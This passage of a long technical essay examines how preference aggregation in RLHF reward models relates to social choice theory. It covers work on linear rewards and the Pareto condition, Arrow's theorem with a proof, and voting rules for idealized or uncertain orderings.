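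They therefore design a rule that also considers unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the option with the most majority wins that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference or an earlier choice. This rule satisfies both axioms. In the seven-option example, it can't put the mixed option first, so it starts with the option that has one unit of the first feature and puts the mixed option second. The resulting ranking is the same as the first person's.

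The rule relies on everyone's ranking being linear, which guarantees that at least one linear ranking respects every unanimous preference. If everyone prefers the medium-length answer and length is the only feature, no linear ranking respects that preference. Reflection could make it less plausible that everyone's ranking is linear. For example, separate weights for two similar defendants' sentences can't express a wish for the defendants to be treated alike.

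### One reward for several groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) claim in *MaxMin-RLHF* that RLHF with a single reward function can't align with diverse preferences. They divide raters into groups that the developer doesn't observe, so the fitted reward reflects the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. If one group makes up 80 percent of raters and picks a over b 90 percent of the time, and the rest do so 10 percent of the time, the pooled rate is 74 percent, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's.

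Their theorem measures how much a group u loses compared with a policy trained on its own reward. It gives a lower bound of the form

$$\text{gap}_u\ \ge\ K\,\Delta_u\,(1-\eta_u)$$

where η_u is the group's share of the raters, and K depends on the features and on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The number Δ_u measures how distinctive the group is. The theorem assumes that u's preferences differ more from those of some reference group than any other group's do, and Δ_u is the difference between u and the runner-up. It also assumes linear rewards with features of limited size. (The proof sketch squares the mismatch between the two rewards, which would seem to give the square of Δ_u(1 − η_u) and so a weaker bound.)

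Part of this gap would exist whatever the reward function, because no single policy can be ideal for two groups whose ideal policies differ. The same is true of idealized orderings if the groups still disagree after reflection. It also applies to the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, which sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains one policy to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off.

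A single score per response can also produce that compromise policy, provided that the reward function is flexible enough in form and that developers don't obtain it by averaging comparisons. Suppose π is any policy that can give exactly the responses the starting model π₀ can give, and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. If developers train with the reward τ ln(π/π₀), the best policy is π itself, as the formula behind direct preference optimization implies.

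The experiments show that averaging can serve a minority badly. In one, 80 percent of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with a positive tone and 20 percent preferred short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the group-based method produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because these preferences are compatible, a single reward for both qualities could have satisfied everyone. In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated the raters. The single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 percent of the time when the two groups were equal in size, 49 percent when the first group was twice as large, and 42 percent when it was ten times as large. Someone who knew each person's idealized ordering could identify the groups and would not need to average them in this way.

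### More flexible functions and better data

A reward function more flexible than a linear one can still violate the Pareto condition. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for the case where people's own preferences are linear and the fitted reward can be any polynomial up to a fixed degree k. Their counterexample uses two features and k(k + 1) + 2 options, which is 8 options for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters.

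For any fixed degree of polynomial, some list of options causes a violation. Raising the degree to m − 1 removes the violation for any given list of m different options, because a polynomial of that degree can give them any scores.

Hollender and Kraiczy also try changing the data. For linear preferences, a comparison between two options depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, the fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about options outside the data. The only other condition is that at least two people have weights in different directions. A developer can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. Someone who had everyone's complete idealized weights could generate those comparisons without asking the raters for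 more.

Even with such data, the fit violates pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. If 51 percent of people have one set of weights and 49 percent have another, the axiom requires the rule to adopt the first group's ranking entirely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. A ranking between the two might be preferable. This doubt is at least as strong for idealized orderings, because a 51 percent majority is just as narrow when people are better informed.

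Nasipuri and colleagues keep the linear reward but add a correction to each option's score. They look for the smallest total correction, which they call slack, that satisfies both axioms with a minimum gap μ between the scores. Where majorities form a cycle, they drop some of the majority preferences but none of the unanimous ones. Corrections alone could produce any ranking of m options with a total slack of about μm²/4, or 2,500μ for a hundred options. Even with the linear reward, some profiles require at least half that amount.

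The corrections also apply only to options on the list. A new response has features but no correction, so the developer can score it only with the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalizes violations by the linear part alone. On a data set of human preferences, this method's linear reward had 16 percent fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

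*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) argues that adding features to a reward model may not help if people's preferences conflict. It divides the model's avoidable loss into two parts. Embedding loss arises when the features don't distinguish responses that people treat differently. Agreement cost arises when no set of scores fits the win rates, as far as the features can distinguish them, for instance because they form a cycle. Adding features reduces the paper's lower bound on embedding loss but, under mild conditions, raises its lower bound on agreement cost.

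In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each wins two thirds of its comparisons with the next. If the features can't distinguish the first response from the third, their combined wins and losses against the second cancel out, and all the loss is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the loss is entirely agreement cost. The total loss is the same in both cases because the best fit gives all three responses the same score.

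Richer features can't make the best possible fit worse, because a model can use finer features to compute any score it could compute from coarse ones, as long as the finer features include the same information. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features in experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, presumably because of how they fitted the rewards, including any limits they placed on the rewards. The tradeoff concerns where the error comes from, and it isn't a reason to prefer an aggregate that ignores distinctions people care about.

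### Storing the aggregate of idealized orderings

The theorem of Ge and colleagues also applies to any system that fits a linear reward to idealized orderings by minimizing such a loss, because it does not assume that the data are noisy or incomplete. The Pareto condition is still worth requiring, since it would be hard to justify overruling a preference that everyone holds after reflection just because the reward model has too few features.

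The limitation comes from the linear reward, not from the aggregate ranking. In the seven-option example, the ranking with the mixed option first is complete, has no cycles, and agrees with every majority, but a linear reward cannot represent it. Someone could first combine the orderings by any rule and then choose a function that can represent the result. Since a single ranking contains no cycles, a sufficiently rich representation would leave no embedding loss or agreement cost.

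An unrestricted function that stores a separate score for every possible response is unrealistic. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of a hundred words. A table of scores would also have no score for a response it doesn't list. Any reward model therefore needs a restricted form to generalize beyond the responses that people have compared.

Still, a linear function of fixed features understates what current reward models can represent. Developers usually train the language model as well as its last layer, so the features can change to fit the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy nonetheless conjecture that their results extend to transformers, the networks on which language models are built, if the architecture is fixed and the parameters are limited in size. Even with fixed features, a linear reward with 4,000 features can rank 4,001 options in any order, for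 almost all feature values. With more options, some rankings become impossible, and eventually most do.

A system may not need to score everything in advance, though. If it has to choose among ten plans and can work out how each person would rank them, it can apply any aggregation rule and store ten numbers. The restriction then affects only the functions that predict each person's ranking. Their predictions may be wrong about what somebody wants, but those errors don't come from combining people's rankings.

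A drawback of deciding this way is that the result can depend on which plans are on the list. With the five people who rank a, b, c or b, c, a, plan b wins the Borda count. If c becomes unavailable and the system counts again, a wins, although nobody has changed her mind about a and b.

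## Arrow's theorem applied to idealized orderings

The Borda count can put b ahead of a only because c is on the list. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that avoids this, by ranking two options only according to how people rank those two, must break some other condition that also looks reasonable. His proof starts from complete, honest and error-free orderings. Idealization would supply orderings of this kind, so nobody can dismiss his theorem by blaming bad data.

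### The theorem and a proof

Take a finite number of people and a fixed list of at least three options. An aggregation rule receives a profile and returns a collective ranking. Ties are allowed in people's orderings and in the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Arrow's five conditions in what has become their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile.
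- Social ordering: the result always compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
- Pareto: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x and y is the same in both.
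- No dictator: there is no one person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everybody else wants.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions. Three options allow 13 orderings, counting ties, so the first condition alone requires even a rule for three people to handle 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

A group of people is decisive if, for any x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof below shows that under the first four conditions a single person must be decisive too.

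It begins by showing that if a group prevails against everybody else on one pair, it prevails on every pair. Suppose the members of a group rank a above b, everybody else ranks b above a, and the collective ranking puts a above b. Consider a profile in which the members rank a, b, c in that order, while everybody else ranks b above both a and c. Each person ranks a and b as before, so by independence the collective ranking still puts a above b. Everyone ranks b above c, so by the Pareto condition the collective ranking does too. By transitivity, it puts a above c. The profile leaves open how people outside the group rank a and c, so by independence the group gets a above c whatever they think. A similar argument, in which the members rank c, a, b and everybody else ranks both b and c above a, gives the group c above b. Repeating these two steps covers every pair, so the group is decisive.

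The next step shows that a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Divide its members into Reds and Blues, and suppose people rank the options like this:

| Who | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reds | a | b | c |
| Blues | b | c | a |
| Everybody else | c | a | b |

Reds and Blues agree that b is above c, and together they are decisive, so the collective ranking puts b above c. If it also puts a above c, the Reds are decisive, because everybody else ranks c above a. If it does not, c is at least level with a, so b must be above a. Only the Blues rank b above a, so the Blues are decisive.

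We can now start with the whole population and keep dividing the decisive group. Because the number of people is finite, we end with one decisive person, who is a dictator.

### Mishra's application to human feedback

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. It assumes that the raters are a fair sample of the users and that each rater has a complete ranking of the outputs. Any rule for combining the rankings that is transitive and satisfies the Pareto condition and independence must then give all the power to a single rater. This application of the theorem is correct, and it works just as well for idealized orderings.

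Mishra's main conclusion is different: there is "no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI democratically. Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions. If we drop or weaken a condition, one rule or many may remain, depending on what we require instead. For example, a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues singles out the Borda count for pooled win rates. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority rule meets every condition.

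An example in the same paper is better support for the claim. Three blocs of raters rank three outputs, in the same rotating pattern as the Reds, the Blues and everybody else:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 45% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 25% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The majorities form a cycle, with 55 percent preferring output 1 to output 2, 75 percent preferring 2 to 3, and 70 percent preferring 3 to 1. Under plurality rule, which counts only first places, output 2 wins with 45 percent. If we instead eliminate the output with the fewest first places and transfer its votes, output 3's votes go to output 1, which wins 55 to 45. (Mishra's text swaps these two winners, listing output 1 for plurality and output 2 for the majority rule for ranked choices.) The Borda scores per 100 raters are 85, 120 and 95 for outputs 1, 2 and 3, which gives the ranking 2, 3,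 1. Ranked pairs, which drops the smallest majority in the cycle, gives the same ranking.

Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule along with the model, or all agree on one. This advice is sensible with or without Arrow's theorem. It would still be useful if developers knew people's considered views perfectly, because two developers with the same idealized profile could build different systems by using different rules.

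### Domain, unanimity and dictators

Arrow required a rule to cover every profile because he imagined choosing the rule before anyone knew what people preferred. This reason doesn't apply to somebody who has already computed the idealized orderings, since she needs a rule for only one profile. But she may have other reasons to want a rule that covers more. The computation could contain errors, and to find out how much they matter she would have to run the rule on neighbouring profiles. The economist Serge Kolm, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested that a procedure's results for preferences people don't actually have are relevant to justifying it. And if a designer commits to a rule before computing the orderings, to reassure everyone that she isn't choosing it for the sake of its winner, Arrow's original reason applies to her too.

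The proof also needs only part of the condition, namely that a few patterns of disagreement are possible over each set of three options. The theorem would still hold if reflection eliminated some strange profiles but left these patterns possible.

Idealization strengthens the case for the Pareto condition, because full information would remove agreement that rests on a mistake. Without it, people can agree by mistake, although Arrow called the condition "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Two neighbours may both prefer a trial to a settlement because each is sure of winning. At least one of them is wrong, and overriding their unanimous preference might benefit both if the trial is expensive. Amartya Sen objected to the condition on other grounds, such as respect for rights. His theorem, which Mishra also applies to AI, is about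 the conflict between the condition and personal rights.

Arrow's definition of a dictator is broader than the ordinary one. The encyclopedia's example is Zelig, a man with no preferences of his own who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig always agrees with one other member, so the outcome always matches his preferences and he counts as a dictator, even though he only follows others. If people influence each other as they reflect, as Yudkowsky intends, someone who always adopted the prevailing view would be a dictator in the same harmless sense.

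But this happens only when some profiles can't occur. If every profile is possible, a dictator gets their way even when everyone else wants the opposite, and better information doesn't justify that. Mishra calls non-dictatorship a weak condition, since a rule that gave two raters all the power would satisfy it, and proposes equal weight for everyone as the truly democratic standard. People who have thought their views through have at least as strong a claim to equal weight as hurried raters do.

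The theorem also implicitly assumes that the rule receives only orderings. Idealized orderings satisfy this assumption by definition. Arrow thought that utilities would add nothing useful, because he saw no meaning in adding one person's utility to another's. Clearer thinking about one's own life doesn't obviously give such a sum meaning.

### Independence

Suppose the 45 percent of Mishra's raters who rank the outputs 2, 3, 1 switch to 2, 1, 3. No rater has changed her ranking of output 1 relative to output 2, but the Borda scores of outputs 1, 2 and 3 go from 85, 120 and 95 to 130, 120 and 50. Output 1 therefore overtakes output 2, which independence rules out.

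This differs from removing an option, though the two are easy to confuse. If we delete output 3 and keep everyone's preferences the same, output 1 beats output 2 by 55 to 45. Arrow himself illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the votes are in, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody's preferences change in that example. The condition lukeprog listed under the same name also concerns which options are available.

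Someone who has complete idealized orderings can avoid such reversals and still violate independence. She can run the Borda count once on a fixed list of outcomes, including impossible ones, and choose the highest-ranked available outcome. If output 3 then becomes impossible, output 2 remains ahead of output 1 by 120 to 85.

Arrow later defended independence by arguing that society can observe what people think of the available options, but not their preferences among options it can't have. This argument was never complete, because independence also excludes preferences that are easy to observe. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would require the collective ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Nader, who was on the same ballot. The argument fails altogether for idealized orderings, because a process that can work out how someone would rank outputs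 1 and 2 after reflection can do the same for output 3, whether or not anyone could produce it.

Another defence of independence is that it limits dishonest reporting. The political scientist Iain McLean warned that rules without independence are open to "gross manipulability", and the third rater exploited this weakness in the Borda count by burying a below c and d. This defence also fails here, because nobody can misreport a computed ordering.

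People also value independence because it protects against vote-splitting. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality rule with 48 percent. Reflection wouldn't prevent this, because nobody in the group is confused about anything.

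The Borda count has the opposite problem, because near-copies can help an option. Suppose 55 percent prefer the Indian restaurant and 45 percent the Chinese one, and we add the Chinese restaurant's basement, which everybody likes slightly less than its main room. Per 100 people, the Indian restaurant scores 110, the main room 145 and the basement 45, so the minority's choice wins. With 98 such copies, an option needs the support of only slightly more than one percent to beat a rival that everyone else prefers. A list of possible futures for the world could easily contain that many minor variations of one future.

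A weaker condition than Arrow's independence, called independence of clones, can also solve this problem. It requires only that adding near-copies of an option doesn't change whether the other options win. Ranked pairs satisfies it. In the basement example, a 55 percent majority prefers the Indian restaurant to each room of the Chinese one, so ranked pairs still puts the Indian restaurant first.

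Some economists think a fair rule ought to violate independence. The encyclopedia gives an example from Marc Fleurbaey in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. A division is more attractive if neither person would rather have the other's basket. To check for such envy, we need to know how each of them ranks the division against the one with the baskets swapped. Suppose we are considering whether Bob should give Ann an apple and an orange. Under independence, we can consult only their rankings of the divisions before and after the gift. Ann wants the gift and Bob doesn't, whichever of the two divisions is free of envy, so a rule that obeys independence can't take envy into account. Their complete idealized orderings would contain the missing comparisons with the swapped divisions.

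Anyone who gives up independence still faces a difficulty, because removing a losing option can change the winner. When majorities form a cycle among three options, any winner would lose to one of the others if the third were removed. Output 2 wins when all three of Mishra's outputs are available, but output 1 wins if output 3 is removed. A rule cannot avoid such reversals if it considers only the available options and follows the majority when two are left.

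These reversals allow manipulation even when the orderings are accurate. The 55 percent who prefer output 1 to output 2 would gain by making output 3 impossible before the decision. They include the 25 percent whose favourite is output 3, because they rank output 2 last. A fixed list that includes impossible outcomes would remove this incentive, but the system might then choose output 2 against a majority because of how people rank something that can't happen. Whoever draws up the list would also have considerable power. Both drawbacks seem bearable compared with having a dictator, but neither comes from a flaw in people's preferences.

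Independence would also be useful in any process people might actually build, because a system that satisfied it could decide between two plans without working out what everyone thinks of the others.

### Leaving conflicts unranked

We could give up the requirement that the collective ranking compares everything, instead of giving up independence. Arrow first defended that requirement as a matter of rational choice, and James Buchanan objected that he was treating a society as if it were an individual. In the second edition of his book, Arrow argued that transitivity makes a choice independent of the path to it. In Mishra's cycle, the majority's choice depends on the path. If a system that follows majorities compares outputs 1 and 2 and then compares the winner with 3, it ends with 3. If it starts with 2 and 3, it ends with 1, and if it starts with 3 and 1, it ends with 2. Whoever sets the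 order of comparison determines the outcome, no matter how wise the people behind the majorities are.

A rule that gives no verdict when people disagree would not produce cyclic rankings. Yudkowsky proposes something like this for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The system would act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, and would leave options open where it can't predict what humanity will decide. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world toward one specific future. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, it would call a programmer or shut itself down safely.

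Arrow's proof uses completeness in only one place. When the collective ranking did not put a above c, we concluded that c was at least level with a. This step fails for a rule that may leave a and c unranked, so its decisive groups don't have to shrink to a single person.

The overlap of any two decisive groups is still decisive. Suppose groups G and H are both decisive. Let the people in both groups rank a, b, c, those only in G rank c, a, b, those only in H rank b, c, a, and everyone else rank c, b, a. All of G ranks a above b, and all of H ranks b above c, so by transitivity the collective ranking has a above c. Only the people in both groups rank a above c, so by the first step of Arrow's proof, they are decisive on their own. There must be such people, because otherwise everyone would rank c above a and the result would violate the Pareto condition. It follows that there is a smallest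 decisive group, which lies inside all the others.

The members of this smallest group form an oligarchy. The collective ranking follows them whenever they all agree, and each can veto any verdict that goes against her preference. In 1969 Allan Gibbard proved this for rules that must compare every pair but don't have to be consistent about ties. He called the result a liberum veto oligarchy, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. John Weymark extended it in 1984 to rules that may leave pairs unranked.

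If a rule treats everybody equally, the oligarchy can only be the whole population, so everybody has a veto. Such a rule gives no verdict on Mishra's three outputs. If even one person out of eight billion came to prefer paperclips after ideal reflection, the rule would also give no verdict on whether turning humanity into paperclips is worse than leaving it alone. Arbital predicts only that nearly everyone would object. The designer must then decide what the system does when there is no verdict. If the system may choose either option, one person's preference can remove everybody's protection. If it must do nothing, anyone who benefits from the status quo can block every change.

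A supermajority rule looks like a reasonable compromise. For example, the system could rank x above y only when more than two thirds of people do. In Mishra's profile, this rule ranks output 2 above output 3 and output 3 above output 1, but it doesn't rank 1 against 2. The rule avoids an oligarchy because its ranking isn't transitive, which would require 2 to be above 1. But the ranking has no cycle, and output 2 is the only one that doesn't lose to another, so the system can choose it.

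The threshold needed to rule out cycles rises with the number of options. A cycle of m options has m links, and nobody with a consistent ordering agrees with more than m − 1 of them, so the links can't all have the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the population. To rule out cycles, a verdict must therefore require the support of more than two thirds of people for three options, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. Once there are as many options as people, a verdict must be unanimous, so everybody has a veto again.

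Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion from this literature that avoiding dictators, oligarchs and vetoers requires weakening independence. CEV avoids them by using more information than Arrow's framework allows. It gives more weight to strong, clear wishes, so a single person who wanted paperclips probably could not block it.

### Several endpoints for one person

When one person's reflection could end in several different orderings, combining them is formally Arrow's problem, with each ordering treated as a voter. But a rule that ignores one of these orderings doesn't wrong anybody, because the orderings aren't people, so Arrow's axioms need a different justification here.

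In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord study a closely related case. They weight each moral theory by a person's confidence in it, as in Newberry and Ord's moral parliament, but some of the theories only rank her options, without indicating how much better one is than another. The natural weight for an endpoint of her reflection would be the probability that she reaches it.

The Pareto condition hardly needs defending here, because if every endpoint ranks a above b, the person would prefer a to b however her reflection turned out. The requirement to have no dictator is less secure, because it is not unfair to let one endpoint decide if it is 99 percent likely. When the probabilities are closer, though, letting one endpoint decide can waste information. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a judge called Julia is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, but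 a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She is undecided between three moral theories.

| Julia's confidence | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (a form of utilitarianism) | convict | retrial | acquit |
| 34% (common-sense morality) | retrial | acquit | convict |
| 31% (a theory based on duties) | acquit | retrial | convict |

If the judge follows her favourite theory, she convicts a man she believes to be innocent. Yet she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and she thinks it almost as likely as conviction to be the best option. A retrial beats each alternative by majority and wins the Borda count with 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction. A dictatorial rule is objectionable because it ignores the information in all the other orderings, and this objection applies to endpoints of idealization as much as to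 moral theories.

Unrestricted domain is harder to justify. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. The same is true of an endpoint if we identify it by the views it contains. A Fred who became a pacifist and a Fred who didn't are different endpoints, so it makes no sense to ask how the pacifist would have voted with the other Fred's values. However, the weights on endpoints do change as we learn more about where reflection is likely to lead.

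MacAskill and colleagues test voting rules for a property they call updating consistency: if a theory and the rule both rank A above B, greater confidence in that theory should not make the rule rank B above A. The Borda count passes, because any weight added to the theory gives more points to A than to B. Rules that always elect an option that beats every other by majority, such as ranked pairs, can fail. They therefore recommend the Borda count, although it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Updating consistency matters little in most elections, where the electorate is fixed before the votes are counted, but it matters for idealized orderings because a prediction of someone's reflection is constantly open to revision.

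Independence has even less support here than it has between people, because endpoints don't vote strategically. Sensitivity to near-copies is still a problem, and *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (Tarsney 2019) raises it against the Borda count. MacAskill had tried to solve it by giving each option a size, so that splitting one option into many would not multiply its influence. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure of size would avoid making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He also objects that the Borda count gives every step down a ranking the same value, as if rankings showed how much better one option is than the next.

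Tarsney prefers a rule that selects the uncovered set. If no majorities are tied, an option belongs to this set unless another option beats both it and everything it beats. In Julia's case, only the retrial qualifies. In the restaurant example, only the Indian restaurant does, and adding the Chinese restaurant's basement as an option doesn't change the result.

The drawback is that the rule sometimes permits several options. For example, a person's reflection might lead to the ordering 1, 2, 3 with a probability of 30 percent, to 2, 3, 1 with 45 percent and to 3, 1, 2 with 25 percent. Each option beats one of the others and loses to the other, so all three belong to the uncovered set. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a manager chooses between three job applicants. They think the most probable ordering should clearly win, because the three orderings are rotations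 of one another. Here the most probable ordering puts option 2 first, and the Borda count also selects option 2.

Which answer is better depends on why she has several endpoints. If one of them is correct and she doesn't know which, the probabilities are evidence, and it seems careless to ignore that option 2 is the most likely to be right. If nothing makes one endpoint more correct than another, each is a person she could become. A 45 percent chance of becoming one of them then reflects which books and friends she is likely to come across, and it is much less obvious that she should defer to it. The right answer for her may be that she can choose any of the three, and her choice would not outvote anyone else.

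## How much idealized orderings would have to differ

Unrestricted domain is the Arrow condition that reflection would most plausibly undermine. It requires a rule to handle every profile, including those in which people disagree in ways that no well-informed person would. One objection to it is that reflection narrows disagreement until the troublesome profiles can't occur. Another is that only one true profile of idealized orderings exists, so there is no second profile to compare it with, as a condition that compares profiles requires.

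### How much agreement is enough

If reflection led everybody to the same ordering, aggregation would be trivial, because any rule that satisfies the Pareto condition would return that ordering. Everybody would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense, since each person's preferences would always prevail. Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, call such dictators innocuous.

Much less agreement is enough to rule out a majority cycle. If more than half of all people share an ordering, a majority agrees with it on every pair. A cycle over three options also requires three particular orderings. Suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Any two majorities share at least one member, so at least one person must rank the options abc, another bca and a third cab. If reflection eliminated any one of these orderings, this cycle could not occur.

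But one of the three orderings can be very rare. If 49.5 percent of people rank a, b, c, another 49.5 percent rank b, c, a, and the last 1 percent rank c, a, b, the majorities form a cycle even though 99 percent of people prefer b to c. Agreement about most options doesn't rule out a cycle either if people still disagree about the best ones. Everybody might rank the worst 97 of a hundred possible futures identically, with extinction at the bottom, and the top three could still form a cycle.

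### Options along a line

Reflection might leave people with different favourites but give their disagreement a simpler structure. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described single-peaked orderings, where the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite in either direction. Everyone must use the same line, but their favourites can be anywhere on it.

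*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the most expensive and cleanest, and gas is in between on both. Someone who cares mainly about cost will rank them coal, gas, wind, and someone who cares mainly about the environment will rank them wind, gas, coal. People in between put gas first. Nobody who thinks only about this trade-off puts gas last.

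Majorities can't form a cycle when orderings are single-peaked. A cycle over three options requires each option to be somebody's last choice, but nobody ranks the middle option last. Longer cycles are also impossible, because if no votes are tied, any longer majority cycle contains a three-option cycle. For an odd number of people without ties in their orderings, majority rule therefore produces a transitive ranking. The winner is the median person's favourite. The median person and everyone to her left prefer it to any option on its right, and they form a majority. Likewise, she and everyone to her right prefer it to any option on its left.

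If idealized orderings were always single-peaked, majority rule would meet all of Arrow's other conditions. We wouldn't need to know which line they were single-peaked on, because a majority vote gives a transitive ranking whichever line it is. However, the assumption becomes much more demanding as the number of options grows. To build a single-peaked ordering from the bottom up, we must put one of the two ends of the line last, then one of the two ends of what remains second to last, and so on. This leaves 2ᵏ⁻¹ orderings of k options, which is 4 out of 6 for three options but only 512 out of 3,628,800 for ten.

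### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings people's orderings closer to a single line. They used deliberative polls, a method developed by co-author James Fishkin. Organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. The study covers thirteen issues across nine polls, each with 132 to 343 participants, who ranked three to five options per issue.

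The measure is the largest share of participants whose orderings fit one common line. The table gives its average before and after the weekend.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on electricity policy in Texas, one on sharing property taxes between towns | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | Three on the goals of electricity supply in Texas | 31% | 42% |
| High | An Australian republic, the British monarchy, an airport in New Haven | 75% | 74% |

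The largest gain, from 52 to 80 percent, was on sharing property taxes around New Haven, where the four options ran from no sharing to compulsory sharing. An experiment within that poll suggests that discussion caused the gain. Half the participants discussed taxes first and the airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In each group, most or all of the gain on taxes came while the group was discussing taxes.

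Learning also seems to matter. List and colleagues divided participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. Among the more knowledgeable, the share on a common line rose by 15 points on average, and among the rest by 5. On the three issues that had already received a lot of attention, it rose by 8 points in the first group and fell by 11 in the second. (The more knowledgeable participants may have differed from the others in other ways too.)

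The participants did not converge on the same favourite, though they seem to have agreed more about what they were disagreeing over. *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive* (Fishkin, 2025) points to evidence that deliberation can reduce polarization, but in these polls agreement about the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average.

This is weak evidence about ideal reflection. On every issue, one option already beat all the others by majority before the weekend, so there was no cycle at the top for deliberation to remove, though it changed which option won on eight of the thirteen issues. Even after deliberation, only about a third of participants had rankings that fitted a common line on the two issues with five options. On the issues with three options, the final average was 74 percent, not far above the 67 percent that the measure guarantees when nobody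 is indifferent.

List and colleagues expect the share to approach 100 percent as people deliberate more, but a weekend is too short to test that. The polls also can't show what would happen if people reflected separately, because participants read the same briefing and talked to each other, which may be how they came to see the options along the same line. Someone who reflects for much longer could also find considerations that the briefing left out. If she learned that gas would ruin a region she cares about, she might rank it below both coal and wind.

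### Several values at once

A line can't represent a choice that involves two or more independent values. Suppose a country has to decide what percentage of its land to leave wild and what percentage of income to redistribute. Ann's ideal is 40 percent for both. Bob wants 60 percent of the land left wild and 40 percent of income redistributed, and Cat wants the reverse. Each prefers outcomes closer to their ideal, measured by distance on a plane with the two percentages as coordinates. Their preferences on each question alone are single-peaked.

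The table shows four majority votes, starting from a compromise. Each vote replaces the current outcome with one that two of the three people prefer.

| Land left wild, income redistributed | Who votes for it | Distance from Ann's ideal | From Bob's | From Cat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46%, 46% | (start) | 8.5 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| 53%, 53% | Bob and Cat | 18.4 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 53%, 28% | Ann and Bob | 17.7 | 13.9 | 34.5 |
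| 28%, 28% | Ann and Cat | 17.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 71%, 71% | Bob and Cat | 43.8 | 32.9 | 32.9 |

All three people prefer the starting point to the final outcome, so a fifth vote would complete a cycle. Taking the median answer to each question separately doesn't avoid the problem, because the result would be Ann's ideal, and Bob and Cat would both rather have 50 percent for each.

Cycles like this are typical when there are several dimensions. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, for an odd number of people with smooth preferences, an outcome that no majority wants to leave generally has to be one person's ideal, and the others must form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions from it. A slight change in one person's values destroys this balance. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that when no such outcome exists and preferences depend on distance, as in the example, a series of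 majority votes can lead from any outcome to any other.

There is no reason to expect reflection to produce Plott's balance. Ann, Bob and Cat agree on the facts, and none of them is confused. Their disagreement would fit on a single line if they came to see one of the two values as unimportant, or decided that the two should always rise and fall together, but considered values need not be that simple.

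However, McKelvey's theorem shows only that a path exists, and a system that has everyone's orderings doesn't have to follow it. The system could instead choose from the uncovered set, as Tarsney recommends. The final outcome in the table isn't in this set, because the starting point beats both that outcome and everything that outcome beats.

### How often cycles occur

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) say that a reward model captures people's preferences if, for any two responses, it gives a higher score to the one a majority prefers. They prove that, when there are no ties, such a reward model exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules it out because each response in the cycle would have to score higher than the next, and so higher than itself. Without a cycle, the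 majority preferences put all the responses in a single order, and any scores that decrease along that order will work. Unlike the limits on linear rewards, this result doesn't depend on the form of the reward model.

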